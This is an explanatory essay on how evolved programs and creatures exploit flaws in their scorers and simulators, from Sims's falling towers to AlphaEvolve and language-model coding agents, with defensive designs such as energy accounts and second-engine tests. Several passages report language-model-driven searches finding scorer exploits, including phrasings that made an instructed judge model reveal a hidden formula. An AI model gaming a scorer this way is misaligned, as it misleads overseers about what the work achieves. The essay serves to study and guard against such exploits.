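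Bäuerle and colleagues collected common exploits during development and put them into the instructions for a critique agent, a language model that examines the scorer before a run begins. Ishibashi's judge, by contrast, reads each program after the scorer has run it. Critique takes much less computation, since one check covers a run that may produce tens of thousands of programs, but it can find only weaknesses that someone could foresee. Bäuerle and colleagues report that the agent was good at finding common exploits, but that new ones still often appeared during runs. They give no counts, so it's hard to say how much it helped.

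The mathematicians usually handled the remaining exploits by doing short runs first, looking at pictures of the results, correcting the scorer and starting again. Sims did something similar when he inspected his best creatures after each run.

### Tolerances and checks at a few points

Georgiev's team also found programs that exploited numerical approximations, much as Sims's swimmers and Cheney's robots had. Some of their problems required a function to be positive everywhere, but the scorer could test only a finite number of points, and some evolved functions weren't positive between them. A physics engine that checks for collisions only once per time step can similarly miss collisions between steps.

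Tolerances also caused trouble. Terence Tao, one of the four mathematicians on the paper, gives an example in his own account, *math discovery at scale*. The team wanted a polygon in which every corner has four other corners at equal distances from it, but their first scorer accepted distances that were only approximately equal. With any such tolerance, corners crowded together can pass as equally distant from a corner further away, although no exact solution lies nearby. Tao lists overly forgiving scoring among the weaknesses that AlphaEvolve was "extremely good" at finding.

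For one geometric problem, the team built a scorer whose errors could only lower the score. They wanted the largest solid object that fits through a corridor with two turns in different directions. Standard software for intersecting shapes built up errors over thousands of steps, so they divided the object into small cells, moved it in very small steps and counted only the cells that provably stayed inside the corridor throughout. This guaranteed a volume of at least 1.81. They estimate the true volume at 1.84, compared with 1.74 and 1.77 for the two previously proposed shapes. An evolved program can't raise its score by exploiting the remaining error in such a scorer, just as a simulated creature can't gain energy by twitching when the integrator's errors only remove it.

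In another experiment the scorer depended on a language model. Evolved programs had to identify a hidden mathematical function by asking simple questions of a second model that had been given it. Testing one program took hundreds of calls to that model, so the team could afford only a very cheap one. They had instructed it never to reveal the function, but certain phrasings made it state the formula, and selection then favoured programs that triggered this quickly. The team fixed the scorer by restricting the model's answers to yes or no.

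### When the source of mutations can read the scorer

Random mutation finds a scoring error by accident. A fault that random trials trigger once in 10,000 would have only a 7% chance of appearing in 742 trials, the largest number of programs per run in the table above. In Ishibashi's experiment, the judge flagged one program in 13 in one of the stronger model's settings and one in 6 in the other.

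A language model can also write a multi-part exploit in one step. As with the overflow bugs, random mutation can build such an exploit gradually only if each part raises the score by itself. A model that has read the scoring code can skip the intermediate steps. Dharna and colleagues similarly argue that powerful models can "supercharge" failures that were already common in older systems.

Access to the scorer doesn't always lead to exploits, though. *AgenticEvolve* (2026) describes an audit of 90 runs in which language models evolved heuristics, or rules of thumb for solving a problem. Error messages revealed the scorer's location on the computer 120 times. No program used that information or read a file outside its own folder. In two runs, the models used error messages to get extra results from the scorer, but those results contained none of the hidden test data.

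Unlike random mutation, a language model can also follow instructions. For example, the prompt in *Component-Aware Feedback for Self-Evolving Programs* (2026) prohibits reading the correct answers or importing the scorer. Such instructions may make exploits rarer, but they don't change how the scorer ranks programs that ignore them.

*Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* (2026) describes evolving programs to decide which parts of a language model's working memory to keep when space is short. Every program was supposed to keep a fixed amount, but the scorer didn't check this, and evolution produced a program that kept everything. According to a note in the starting program, special markers protected the scoring logic from changes, but the evolution software did not enforce them. The researchers added the missing check and ran the tests again.

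Selection can also favor programs that don't fully follow an instruction, without any cheating. Georgiev's team asked AlphaEvolve for a method of tiling an n-by-n grid that would work for every n, a problem from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, but scored the programs only on grids where n was a perfect square, such as 16 or 25. AlphaEvolve found the best possible tilings for all perfect squares, but its results on other grids were inconsistent.

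## What the cases have in common and where they differ

The table compares fourteen of the cases, from Sims's falling towers of 1994 to the incomplete schedules of 2026.

| Case | What the score measured | Fault | How people noticed | Repair |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sims's falling towers | Average speed over the ground | A fall counted as travel | Looking at the best creatures | Let bodies settle before scoring |
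| Krčah's flipping poles | Height of the block that started lowest | Turning over raised that block | Scores nearly ten times better, then watching | Not reported |
| Sims's twitching swimmers | Swimming speed | The integrator added energy | Unrealistic speeds | A more accurate integrator |
| Sims's colliding jumpers | Height of the jump | Collision code threw bodies upwards | Impossibly high jumps | Corrected collision code |
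| Cheney's soft robots | Distance travelled | Small bodies got long time steps and sank into the floor | Not reported | More damping, a larger minimum size, a new time-step rule |
| Taylor and Massey's one-push swimmers | Distance travelled | One glide could beat repeated strokes | Looking at the creatures | More weight on late speed, with partial success |
| Hide-and-seek ramps | Whether hiders stayed out of sight | Ramps could pass through walls | Visible in the games | A penalty for removing objects, in a simpler version |
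| Feldt's aircraft brakes | Penalty points for unsafe landings | An invalid number passed every check | Nearly perfect scores too early | Corrected calculation |
| Q*bert | Game points | Endless points after the first level | A score about 40 times the record | Not reported |
| Khepera without noise | Fast, straight driving | Turns of exactly 90 degrees | The real robot hit things | Noise that matched measurements |
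| Doom in a learned simulator | Survival time | Monsters failed to fire | Poor scores in the actual game | More randomness |
| GenProg and the deleted files | Match with stored answers | Missing files earned full marks | Sudden perfect scores, then reading the programs | A changed scorer or a ban on the behaviour |
| Circle packing by coding agents | Sum of the radii | The scorer accepted impossible packings | Scores above the geometric limit | A cap on scores, and a second model as judge |
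| Incomplete schedules | Finishing time | Nothing checked for missing transactions | Checking the output again | Left the exploit out of the comparison |

In half of these cases the score was implausible. But the towers and the one-push swimmers had believable scores, so a researcher who looked only at the scores would have had no reason to investigate further. For the Khepera and Doom, the evidence came from a test outside the simulator.

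### Four steps to a population of exploiters

An exploit fills a population only if four things happen:

1. For some behaviour, the score differs from what the designer intended.
2. The search tries that behaviour, or something close enough to lead to it.
3. The behaviour is easier to find than the intended one, or it scores higher.
4. Selection copies it faster than mutation breaks it.

Every case in the table starts with a mismatch between the score and what the researchers intended. For the towers, the poles and the incomplete schedules, the mismatch was in the scoring rule. For the twitching swimmers, the soft robots and the aircraft brakes, it was in the simulator. It can also be only in the trial conditions. Lehman and colleagues describe an experiment in which small evolved networks had to learn which objects were food and which were poison. The program always alternated food and poison,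 so the best networks ignored the objects and alternated between eating and not eating, until the researchers randomised the order.

A mismatch does no harm until the search finds it. The Q*bert bug went unreported through decades of human play because the sequence of moves that triggers it is so unusual. The five-in-a-row network's distant move and the hide-and-seek agents' box surfing also depended mainly on how far the search reached. Coding agents that can read the scorer need much less searching to find a mismatch.

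The towers and the one-push swimmers depended on being easy to find. Suppose each trial has a chance p_e of producing the exploit and a chance p_h of producing the first useful version of the intended behaviour, and whichever appears first takes over. The exploit then wins with probability

p_e / (p_e + p_h)

If the chance of finding an exploit is 1 in 1,000 and the chance of finding a walking gait is 1 in 50,000, evolution finds the exploit first and settles on it about 98% of the time, even if a fully evolved walker would have scored higher. The twitching swimmers and the impossible circle packings succeeded because of their high scores, so they could displace legitimate solutions that had appeared earlier.

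Some harmless behaviours also evolve because they are easy to discover. Lehman and colleagues describe how Richard Watson and Sevan Ficici evolved two-wheeled robots to drive to a light. In the textbook solution, each light sensor drives the opposite wheel, but this needs a delicate balance that only a tiny share of genotypes achieve. A very large share produce a robot that spins towards the light in loops, and this behaviour often evolved. The spinning robots looked inefficient, but they kept working at higher motor speeds and were less likely to get stuck in corners.

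The brake exploit and the incomplete schedules each began as a single accident and spread through the population by copying. The program that deleted GenProg's answer files is the exception, because it also gave its competitors perfect scores, so selection did not favor it over them.

The four steps don't require a written fitness function. Charles Ofria studied self-copying programs that competed to replicate, and he wanted to stop them from evolving faster replication. He measured each mutant's replication rate in a separate test environment and eliminated any mutant that was faster than its parent. Replication rates stayed level for a while, then rose. The test environment always supplied the same inputs, and some programs had evolved to stop replicating when they received those inputs.

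Ofria then gave the test the same random inputs as the normal environment, but programs evolved that used the speed-up only some of the time. A program that used it half the time had a 50% chance of passing. In effect, the test had become part of selection, so programs that passed it for the wrong reason spread. Ofria finally solved the problem by tracking replication rates along each line of descent and removing any program that replicated faster than its ancestors.

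### Selection that scores a cloud of mutants

An evolution strategy, the kind of method that found the Q*bert bug, doesn't copy successful individuals as Sims's program did. It moves one parent towards the best of a cloud of mutants. Lehman, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *ES Is More Than Just a Traditional Finite-Difference Approximator*, point out that a common form of this method improves the average score of the cloud, not the score of the parent:

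J(θ) = average of f(θ + σε)

Here θ stands for the parent's parameters, f for the score, ε for noise drawn from a bell curve and σ for the spread of the cloud.

This puts exploits that need exact settings at a disadvantage. If an exploit works only when one parameter is within a tenth of σ of a particular value, only 8% of a parent's mutants can use it, even if the parent has exactly that value. If those mutants score ten times as much as a legitimate behaviour that tolerates the noise, and the rest score nothing, the mutants average only 0.8 times the legitimate score. If two parameters have to be that exact, the average falls to 0.06 times. In Sims's scheme the parent would have survived unchanged, however many of its offspring failed.

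Lehman, Chen and colleagues tested the idea on artificial problems with two parameters. In one, the score rose along a path that steadily narrowed. An evolution strategy that spread its mutants widely stopped partway because too many of them fell off the path, while a method that followed the slope at a single point reached the end. An honest skill that needs precision would be lost in the same way.

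In another problem, a strip with no reward separated the start from a better region. The widely spread population got across because some mutants landed on the far side, while the single-point method got stuck. Spreading mutants widely could therefore make some all-or-nothing simulator bugs easier to reach.

The researchers then compared walking controllers for a simulated humanoid, each with about 167,000 parameters and a score of about 6,000. They trained the controllers with an evolution strategy, a genetic algorithm that kept the best 5% of its population, or TRPO, a reinforcement learning method. They made 1,000 noisy copies of each controller and compared the copies' median score with the original's. Across ten controllers per method, those trained with the evolution strategy kept significantly more of their score than the others.

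The experiment measured tolerance to noise in the parameters and did not count exploits. Lehman, Chen and colleagues say it is only speculation that such controllers would also tolerate other kinds of noise, such as changes in their surroundings.

*Evolution Strategies Converges to Finite Differences* (2020) argues that, as the number of parameters grows, evolution strategies converge with finite differences, which estimates a slope by changing the parameters slightly and measuring how the score responds. It also argues that with a small σ both methods follow the ordinary slope of the score, in which case an evolution strategy would have little protection against narrow exploits. The protection depends on whether the noise is large compared with the distance over which the score changes. The humanoid result suggests that the noise was large enough in that experiment, since TRPO's controllers,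 which had reached the same score by following the ordinary slope, tolerated the noise less well.

### A claim about language models

*Evolution Strategies at Scale* (Qiu, Gan and colleagues, 2025) applies an evolution strategy to language models with billions of parameters. It reports that the method was less prone to reward hacking, the usual machine learning term for exploiting the scoring rule. In the relevant experiment, the reward depended only on how close an answer came to the length of a short correct answer, not on whether the answer was right.

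The evolution strategy was compared with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that samples several answers to a question and makes the better-scoring ones more likely. GRPO sometimes produced short strings of nonsense symbols when it had little or no penalty for drifting from the original model. A larger penalty prevented this. The evolution strategy produced no such answers, even without a penalty.

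Qiu and colleagues hypothesize that GRPO has many chances to find a nonsense answer that scores well because it adds randomness at every word. The evolution strategy adds noise once, to the whole network, and they suggest that a network that exploits the score usually has few neighbours that also score well.

The update rule limits the influence of a single lucky mutant, as it did for the Q*bert networks. Qiu and colleagues tested 30 altered models per round and rescaled their scores to a standard deviation of 1. If one model finds an exploit and the other 29 have identical scores, the update moves the parent only about 9% of the way towards the exploiter, however high its score.

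The evidence for the claim is thin because it comes from one task and one model, with four runs in each of the two reported settings. If each run had a 30% chance of producing an exploit, all eight would still be clean about 6% of the time. The paper also doesn't report how many GRPO runs produced nonsense.

Evolution strategies can find exploits, since methods of this family found both the Q*bert bug and the trick that stopped Doom's monsters from firing. I think the selection rule matters for exploits that need exact settings and much less for broad ones, such as a tower that falls over, because slightly different towers fall over too.

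### Keeping the best of each kind

Quality-diversity search limits an exploit by changing what it competes against. Cully, Clune and colleagues (2014) used this approach in *Robots that can adapt like animals* to give a six-legged robot a large stock of different gaits, so that if a leg broke it could quickly find one that still worked.

MAP-Elites divides the possible behaviours into cells and keeps the best controller found for each. It repeatedly picks a stored controller at random, mutates a copy and simulates it. If the mutant performs better than the controller stored in its cell, it replaces that controller. The cells were defined by the share of time each foot touched the ground, rounded to 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1. With six feet, that makes 5⁶ = 15,625 cells, and after 40 million simulations the map held about 13,000 gaits.

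A controller can't take over such a map through a high score alone. Any controller in a cell has a 1 in 13,000 chance of being the next parent, whether it moves at walking speed or a hundred times faster. Its descendants can replace another gait only if they move in that gait's style and score higher. But a simulator fault that helps every style of movement, such as an integrator that adds energy, could still let controllers that exploit it take over one cell after another.

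MAP-Elites also exposes more faults, because it tries to fill cells that a designer would never think to test. One cell was for gaits in which no foot touched the ground. According to Lehman and colleagues, the team thought this was impossible, but MAP-Elites filled the cell with the upside-down elbow walk. The measurement ignored the first few tenths of a second, so the robot's starting position didn't count.

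Batra, Fontaine and colleagues (2023), in *Proximal Policy Gradient Arborescence for Quality Diversity Reinforcement Learning*, built a similar map for a simulated humanoid, based on how long each foot touched the ground. Their system filled 99% of the map, while a version without the foot measurements filled 32%. The best controllers from the two versions scored almost the same, so the extra variety did not noticeably lower the top score.

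Dharna and colleagues trace the hip-sliding humanoid to this work. A fast hip slide could have replaced every walker in an ordinary evolutionary run, but in the map it would take over only the cells with little foot contact, leaving the walkers in their own cells.

### Creativity or cheating

Elbow walking is physically valid and has exactly the behaviour that defines the empty cell. It would still have been a problem on the real robot, because flipping over to walk this way could produce a false score. Cully and colleagues measured the real robot's speed with a camera mounted on top of it. When damage made the robot flip over, the software could report that it had travelled several metres forwards or backwards. They therefore counted any distance below zero or above 2 metres in a five-second trial as zero.

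Adrian Thompson's evolved circuit is harder to classify. Thompson used a chip whose connections a computer can rearrange, and after 5,000 generations he had evolved a circuit that could perfectly tell a high-frequency signal from a lower one. But the circuit worked only at his laboratory's temperature, and it depended on manufacturing quirks of that particular chip. When Thompson switched off parts that weren't connected to the main circuit, it performed worse, apparently because those parts had affected it electromagnetically.

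The circuit ran in real physics and passed its test without any simulator error, so imagining the same behaviour under perfect physics doesn't settle this case. But the test covered only one chip in one room, and an engineer would want a design that also works on other chips.

Lehman and colleagues list Thompson's circuit and elbow walking among solutions that exceeded the experimenters' expectations. They argue that evolution in a computer is creative by a standard definition, which requires something both original and effective. They also treat simulator exploits as a benefit, because the exploits expose faults that would otherwise remain in the software.

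Some of their examples support the first argument well. Babak Hodjat's system evolved a solution to a logic problem with what seemed to be too few rules. The researchers suspected a scoring error, but when they tested every possible case, the solution was always correct. It needed fewer rules because it relied on the order in which the software evaluated them. Peter Bentley's system evolved table designs, and a table built from one of them stayed in use for nearly twenty years.

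An engineer could reply that a solution is effective only if it does the intended job, and a falling tower only raises the score. Thompson's circuit did its job but would be useless in a product, while Watson and Ficici's spinning robots coped with differences between individual machines. It is better to judge a solution by whether it still works when its surroundings change than by whether it surprised anyone.

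The engineer could also object that debugging takes time. Creating one map of gaits took Cully and colleagues about two weeks on a multi-core computer, so a fault discovered afterwards could mean another two weeks of computing. Evolution can also work around a fault and hide it. David Moriarty and Risto Miikkulainen evolved networks to move a simulated robot arm towards a target, and found that a new version of the simulator had disabled the arm's main motor. The evolved networks still solved the task by turning the elbow slowly away from the target and whipping it back, which swung the whole robot round. The researchers looked for a fault only because evolution had taken five times as long as before.

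I think the engineer is right about anything that has to work outside the simulator. But for a biologist who wants to know what selection can produce, Thompson's circuit is a success, and an exploit can be the most interesting result of the experiment.

### How far the anecdotes can be trusted

Much of the evidence consists of anecdotes from researchers whose results surprised them. Lehman and colleagues asked for such anecdotes on mailing lists, received 90 submissions and published 32 as a "greatest hits" collection, with the contributors as co-authors. Dharna and colleagues published 26 more, 16 of them new first-hand accounts. Neither collection counts the runs in which nothing went wrong. The 90 submissions could have come from 200 experiments or from 20,000, so the collections can't show how common exploits are.

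Lehman and colleagues say the most common source of surprise in the field is probably the difference between what researchers intend to select for and what they actually select for. This is an informed impression, and they suggest that a survey could measure how often researchers are surprised.

The selection of stories could make exploits seem more or less common than they are. People remember and submit the funny cases, which makes exploits look more frequent and more extreme. But small exploits go unreported, because a swimmer that gains 3% of its speed from integration error looks like a good swimmer.

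Accounts also disagree about details, such as what caused Feldt's perfect scores and which object the hiders ran off with. They agree on what the program did in each case, so I trust them more on the behaviour than on the mechanism.

The repairs are better evidence of what caused the cheating than the stories alone. For example, the *NERO* robots stopped climbing walls once the developers fixed the game engine. The task stayed the same, so the repair worked as a small before-and-after experiment.

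A few researchers counted how often cheating occurred, and their rates range from none of 120 winning programs in one circle-packing test to one of three Q*bert runs. These rates depend so much on the task and the scorer that an average would be meaningless.

*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) reports a controlled experiment in which researchers used GRPO to train language models with an automatic checker that accepted some wrong answers. Over 20 rounds, the share of answers that the checker accepted rose from 69.5% to 99.4%, while the share that was correct fell from 30.5% to 2.2%. Among the accepted answers, the share that was wrong rose from 56.2% to 97.8%. All five repetitions showed the same pattern. The models could already get wrong answers past the checker when this training began, so the experiment measured how training spreads an exploit, not how often a search finds one.

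## Designing simulated environments that withstand selection

A designer who knows how exploits arise can keep bodies within the range where the simulator works well and check the best creatures during and after a run, rather than waiting for someone to notice a strange one.

Switching to a better physics engine doesn't solve the problem. In *Design of a Physics Abstraction Layer for Improving the Validity of Evolved Robot Control Simulations* (2009), Boeing tested thirteen engines on friction, bouncing, collisions and joints, and none did well on everything. In *20 Years of Reality Gap* (2017), Mouret and Chatzilygeroudis tried three engines with their own robots and found none notably more accurate. They doubt that any simulator will ever be both fast enough for evolution and accurate enough to close the reality gap easily. Designers therefore have to assume that any engine they choose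 has errors.

### Limits on bodies and a time step that fits them

Some useful limits follow from simple formulas. When a foot sinks into the floor before the engine detects the contact, the contact spring starts with energy that the foot never supplied. In the worst case, this free energy, as a share of the foot's own kinetic energy, is

kh²/m

where k is the stiffness of the spring, h the time step and m the mass of the foot. Speed cancels out, because a faster foot sinks deeper but also has more energy of its own. A minimum mass therefore reduces the share, and a speed limit doesn't. With a stiffness of 10,000 newtons per metre and a step of 1 millisecond, a 1-kilogram foot can gain 1% and a 100-gram foot 10%.

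Speed limits matter especially for joints and thin walls. If an engine moves a limb in a straight line during each step, a gap of roughly r(ωh)²/2 opens at the joint, where r is the distance from the joint to the limb's centre, ω is the limb's turning speed and h is the length of the step. Miconi and Channon allowed 4 radians per second and used a step of 0.01 seconds, so a limb whose centre is half a metre from the joint would open a gap of 0.4 millimetres. A limit on muscle force can't replace the speed limit, as Taylor and Massey's exploding creatures showed.

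Fast, light and strong creatures often score well, so the population will probably end up at the permitted limits of speed, mass and strength. The engine has to be accurate at those limits, not just in the middle of the range. Before the run, the designer can test this in a few trials by building the most extreme permitted creature by hand, with the lightest part on the strongest muscle at the highest speed, and measuring how much energy it gains.

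The designer can also use these limits to choose a time step. If the lightest part weighs 100 grams, limiting the worst-case gain to 1% requires a step of about 0.32 milliseconds, or 32,000 steps in a ten-second trial. If it weighs at least 1 kilogram, a step of 1 millisecond is short enough, and the trial needs only 10,000 steps. Stability alone allows much longer steps. Semi-implicit Euler stays stable for the 100-gram foot on this spring at steps of up to about 6 milliseconds, but at that length the spring could start with four times the foot's energy.

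Every creature should get the same time step, or one that depends only on measured error. Cheney's soft robots shrank because their size determined their time step. An adaptive integrator removes that incentive, and Kurtz and Castro's tests show that it doesn't have to be slow.

The same rule applies to anything else a design can supply to its own scorer. The programs that planned data transfers between cloud centres were scored on false prices because they submitted the price list themselves.

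### An energy account for every trial

During a run, the program can check whether each creature's energy came from somewhere legitimate. Let ΔE be the change in the creature's energy over the trial, including the energy of motion, height and any springs. Let W be the work its muscles did, and D the energy it lost to drag, friction and damping. The unexplained energy is

R = ΔE − W + D

In a perfect simulation, R is zero. The muscle work is the sum, over all joints and time steps, of the joint's torque times its turning speed times h. The program should use the average of the speeds before and after each step, because using only one of them adds its own error.

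The check would be useless for swimmers without the drag term, D. Suppose a twitching swimmer's muscles do 50 joules of work, drag removes 500 joules, and the creature ends the trial with 5 joules more than it started with. R is then 455 joules, so about nine tenths of the energy it used came from the integrator. Without D, the result would be −45 joules, as if the creature had just lost a little energy to the water.

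Contacts need a separate check, because the contact spring's push is part of the simulated physics and may not appear in R. A floor that doesn't move can store energy and return it, but can't return more than it absorbed. If a foot arrives with 4.5 joules and leaves with 9, the floor's recorded loss is −4.5 joules. A negative loss over a whole landing points to a fault in the contact calculation.

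A similar account for momentum catches some exploits that an energy account would miss. Muscles exert equal and opposite forces on the two parts they connect, so they can't change a creature's total momentum; only gravity, the ground, the water or another object can. The hide-and-seek agents surfed on boxes because their movement force came from outside their bodies. An energy account might have recorded that force as muscle work and shown no error, but a momentum account would have shown a box and its rider speeding up without a push from the floor.

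In a simulation like Feldt's of aircraft brakes, the program should accept a trial only when R lies within a stated range. A rule that rejects a trial when R is too large would let not-a-number through, because any greater-than or less-than comparison with it is false.

A falling tower passes the energy test because its energy came from its starting height, but the designer can still see from the energy account that its muscles did no work.

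The engine already calculates the forces and speeds, so tracking energy should take little extra computation. None of the researchers whose creatures gained free energy describes doing this during evolution, so the argument for it is based on mechanics rather than experiment.

### Running the leaders again at half the time step

Some engines don't report the forces needed to account for a creature's energy. In that case, the designer can rerun the best creatures with half the time step. A creature that doesn't exploit numerical error should score about the same, while one that does should score differently.

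The test works even if a smaller time step doesn't eliminate the exploit. A muscle that always pulls at its maximum force gains energy from the Euler method at a rate proportional to the step h, while drag removes energy at a rate proportional to the square of the limb's speed. The limb settles at the speed where these rates are equal, which is proportional to √h, so halving the step makes a twitching swimmer about 29% slower. The worst-case gain from a late contact check falls faster. The bounce that a 0.01-second step doubled to 92 centimetres reaches only 58 centimetres with a 0.005-second step.

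If the program reruns the five highest-scoring creatures in a population of 300, and each rerun takes twice the compute of a normal trial, it adds the equivalent of ten trials, or about 3%. That is little enough to do every generation, which matters because a strong exploit can fill a population like Sims's in about four generations.

The program should compare scores, not paths, because tiny numerical differences grow when bodies touch the ground, and two simulations of even an honest walker will drift apart. Scores vary too. If an honest creature's score varies by 10% from trial to trial, the difference between two single trials varies by about 14%. A rule that reacts to any drop of more than 20% would then raise a false alarm for about 8% of honest leaders and catch the 29% drop roughly three times in four.

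A second stage can identify the false alarms. For each flagged creature, the program runs ten trials at each step length from slightly different starting positions and compares the averages, which takes as much computing time as 30 ordinary trials. With five leaders, there would be a false alarm about every two or three generations, so the whole procedure would add about 7% to the computing time. An exploit that passes the check in one generation would probably be caught in the next.

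Halving the time step doesn't help with faults that don't depend on it, such as an invalid number that passes every comparison.

### How a filter becomes part of selection

If the program deletes every creature that fails a check, the check becomes part of selection, as it did when Ofria tested his self-copying programs for faster replication.

Selection favoured the programs that sped up only some of the time, because each mutant was tested once but kept the benefit afterwards. Suppose the speed-up doubles a program's replication rate and a mutant uses it half the time. The mutant has a 50% chance of passing the test, and if it passes, it replicates 1.5 times as fast on average. After two generations, it has 0.5 × 1.5² = 1.125 times as many expected descendants as a program that never uses the speed-up. This calculation ignores the new tests that later mutations bring.

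Ofria's final fix, which tracked replication rates along each line of descent, probably worked because it no longer relied on a single test to predict a program's later behaviour.

A filter also has to be very reliable to stop an exploit under strong selection. In a population like Sims's, each survivor leaves about five copies, counting itself. If a filter catches each exploiter with probability p, the number of exploiters multiplies by 5(1 − p) each generation, so the filter stops the spread only if p is above 80%. With p at 75%, exploiters still increase by a quarter every generation. Those that get through have similar offspring, so the filter is likely to catch a smaller share of them over time.

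The step-halving check should therefore alert the researcher without changing the scores. Restarting evolution after every alarm and keeping the first run without one still selects for exploits that the check can't detect, so the researcher should hold back at least one test until the final run has been chosen.

### Fixing, penalising or discarding

When a check finds an exploit, the designer can correct the cause, lower the creature's score or throw the creature out.

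| Response | What selection then favours | Main cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fix the simulator or the scoring rule | Whatever scores best under the corrected rules, including other faults | Finding the cause and starting again |
| Penalise the behaviour | Versions that are milder or harder to detect | Choosing the size of the penalty |
| Discard the creature | Creatures just inside the limit | Losing honest creatures that look suspicious |

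Of these approaches, only fixing the simulator removes the reward for exploiting a bug. Once the developers of *NERO* corrected the engine, they didn't need a detector for robots that climbed walls. But a repair makes all earlier scores meaningless, and the next run may reveal another fault. Punch's physicist colleagues gave up after the second impossible result. For a system as slow as Taylor and Massey's, five rounds of patching would take 20 to 40 hours of computing, plus the time to find the cause of each fault.

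Under truncation or tournament selection, a penalty has no effect if the exploiter still ranks ahead of the creatures that don't cheat, and a penalty that puts it at the bottom is the same as discarding it. A graded penalty works better if the designer can measure the cheating. For example, the designer could multiply a creature's score by W/(W + R), the share of its energy gain that came from its muscles. The swimmer that got 455 of its 505 joules from the integrator would keep about a tenth of its score, and a creature with a small error would lose almost nothing. Creatures would then score higher the less they relied on the exploit, but the formula would also reward any trick that makes W look larger.

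Discarding a trial makes sense when it has no meaningful score, for instance after a body explodes or a number becomes invalid. It works less well against exploits that stay just under a limit, such as Taylor and Massey's cap on engine warnings, or that a judging model fails to detect.

Fixing the simulator is the best choice when designers can find the bug, which is easier if they notice the exploit early, while the creature is still simple. Penalties work better for behaviour that is physically possible but unwanted, such as running out of an arena.

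### Testing in a second physics engine

An exploit that depends on one engine's errors should fail in an engine with different errors. Boeing tested this idea on a walking robot 35 centimetres tall with five motors in each leg. He wrote software that gave several physics engines a common interface, so he could build the robot once and run it in all of them.

In his main experiment, a population of 100 controllers evolved for 500 generations. The program tested each controller in several engines, rescaled each engine's scores by their average and spread, and added them up. Without the rescaling, one engine would have dominated the total because it consistently gave higher scores than another. A controller that fell over in any engine got zero.

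Boeing also evolved eight controllers, each in a single physics engine, and ran all of them on the real robot. Only two took any steps, and one of those managed half a step at best, which he put down to luck. All eight controllers evolved in several engines walked, and six did about as well as a gait designed by hand. If the two methods were equally good, a split of eight against two would happen by chance about 0.3% of the time. However, the best single-engine controller outperformed one of the eight evolved in several engines, so the method did not guarantee a better gait.

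Evolution took 1.8 times as long with two engines as with one, and about 4.5 times as long with five. The time grows a little more slowly than the number of engines because a controller that fails in one engine doesn't need testing in the others. Boeing had also used a slower, more detailed simulator for an earlier robot, where each gait took more than a week on five computers and two of the four gaits worked. Using several engines took less than a fifth of that computing time, although the success rates can't be compared reliably because the robots were different. *Leveraging multiple simulators for crossing the reality gap* (Boeing and Bräunl, 2012) proposes the same approach for transferring evolved controllers directly to physical robots.

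Controllers selected in several engines can still exploit an error that all the engines share. The alternative is to evolve them in one engine and save another for a final test. One controller evolved in a single engine walked in that engine but fell in another and on the real robot, so a test in the second engine would have predicted the robot's fall. Fifty such trials add less than 0.2% to a run of 30,000. Most of the extra work is rebuilding the creature for the second engine.

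When two engines give different results, the mismatch doesn't show which one is right. In *Sim-to-Sim-to-Real Transfer for Small Autonomous Vehicles*, Buitenweg trained driving models in a detailed simulator and used a simpler one to estimate how they would drive in reality. The estimates were useful but not reliable enough to replace real tests. The reverse setup, training in the simple simulator and testing in the detailed one, worked much less well.

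Lei and colleagues combined both uses in their 2025 work on a humanoid robot, with three simulators for training and a fourth for testing.

If testing in a second engine is too much work, the designer can change a physical property that stayed fixed during evolution. In *Stochastic Ontogenesis in Evolutionary Robotics*, Stanton evolved four-legged simulated robots to cross a wall on ground with constant friction, then tested them with friction that changed from trial to trial. Robots evolved without noise did significantly worse on the new ground, while those evolved with random changes to their neural connections did not. The test exposes fragile controllers, but not exploits that work at any level of friction.

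The next table gives the results that the mechanics of five earlier cases would lead one to expect.

| Exploit | Energy and momentum account | Half the time step | Second engine |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Falling tower | Shows that muscles did no work | Same score | Same score |
| Twitching swimmer | Large unexplained energy | Lower score | Lower score if the integrator is better |
| Soft robot sinking into the floor | Floor returns more than it took | Lower score | Probably a lower score |
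| Invalid number from the brake program | Caught if the test accepts only valid values | Same score | Caught if the new code checks for it |
| Surfing on boxes | Momentum appears without a push | Same score | Same score if the movement rule is copied |

### Learning where the simulator can be trusted

The final test of a controller meant for a real machine is the machine itself, but real trials are slow. *Crossing the Reality Gap* (Mouret, Koos and Doncieux, 2013) describes the transferability approach, which uses a few real trials to learn which behaviours the simulator models accurately and steers evolution towards them.

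One experiment evolved gaits for a four-legged robot with eight motors. Two parameters determined each gait, and its score was the distance covered in ten seconds. Over ten runs, the best gaits evolved in simulation covered an average of 1,294 millimetres in the simulator but 411 on the physical robot.

With only two numbers to vary, the researchers could test the whole range of gaits. They ran 5,500 trials in the simulator and 5,500 on the robot, which is about 15 hours of walking. Scores had four main peaks in the simulator but seemed to have one on the real robot. Gaits in one corner of this range scored high in simulation and very poorly in reality. But many others covered more than 900 millimetres in both, about as far as gaits tuned by hand.

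A transferability function takes a description of a behaviour and returns a score for how closely simulation matches reality. Mouret and colleagues described each gait by the distance covered, the average height of the robot's centre and its final heading, all measured in simulation. They measured the match by comparing the robot's simulated path with its real one. For gaits that the robot had not tried, the program estimated the match from those it had:

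T(x) = Σ wᵢTᵢ / Σ wᵢ

Here Tᵢ is the measured match of tested gait i, and the weight wᵢ falls as that gait's description gets further from x. If the weight is one over the squared distance, a gait at distance 1 from a tested gait with a match of 0.9, and at distance 3 from another with a match of 0.2, gets an estimate of 0.83.

Selection then favored gaits with both a high simulated score and a high estimated match. A population of 40 gaits evolved for 200 generations. Every 20 generations, the robot tried the gait that differed most from the others, and the program updated its estimates. At the end, the researchers took the gait with the best simulated score among those whose estimated match was above a chosen level. The run used about 8,000 simulated trials and 10 real ones, and the real trials totaled less than two minutes of walking.

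The resulting gaits covered almost the same distance in simulation and reality, and they did better on the robot than the gaits from every other method tested, including evolving directly on the robot with 20 trials and adjusting a simulated gait on the robot afterwards. Mouret and Chatzilygeroudis later put the difference between simulated and real scores at less than 10% with the transferability approach and more than 100% without it. The gaits fell short of the best possible distance, about 1,500 millimetres, because the method gives up some speed for predictability.

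Mouret and colleagues argue that learning a simulator's limits is easier than correcting it. To correct the simulator, a program has to learn the mechanics of a walking robot from a few trials, whereas learning its limits may take only a simple rule, such as that a robot whose centre rises above a certain height is making an unrealistic jump.

The estimated match also affects selection, so exploits could accumulate where the estimate is wrong. Unlike Ofria's fixed test, the estimate changes as the population changes, because the robot keeps trying new gaits. The next gait it tries may be one whose estimate is wrongly high. But ten trials can't cover every kind of gait, so the researcher still has to test the final one on the robot.

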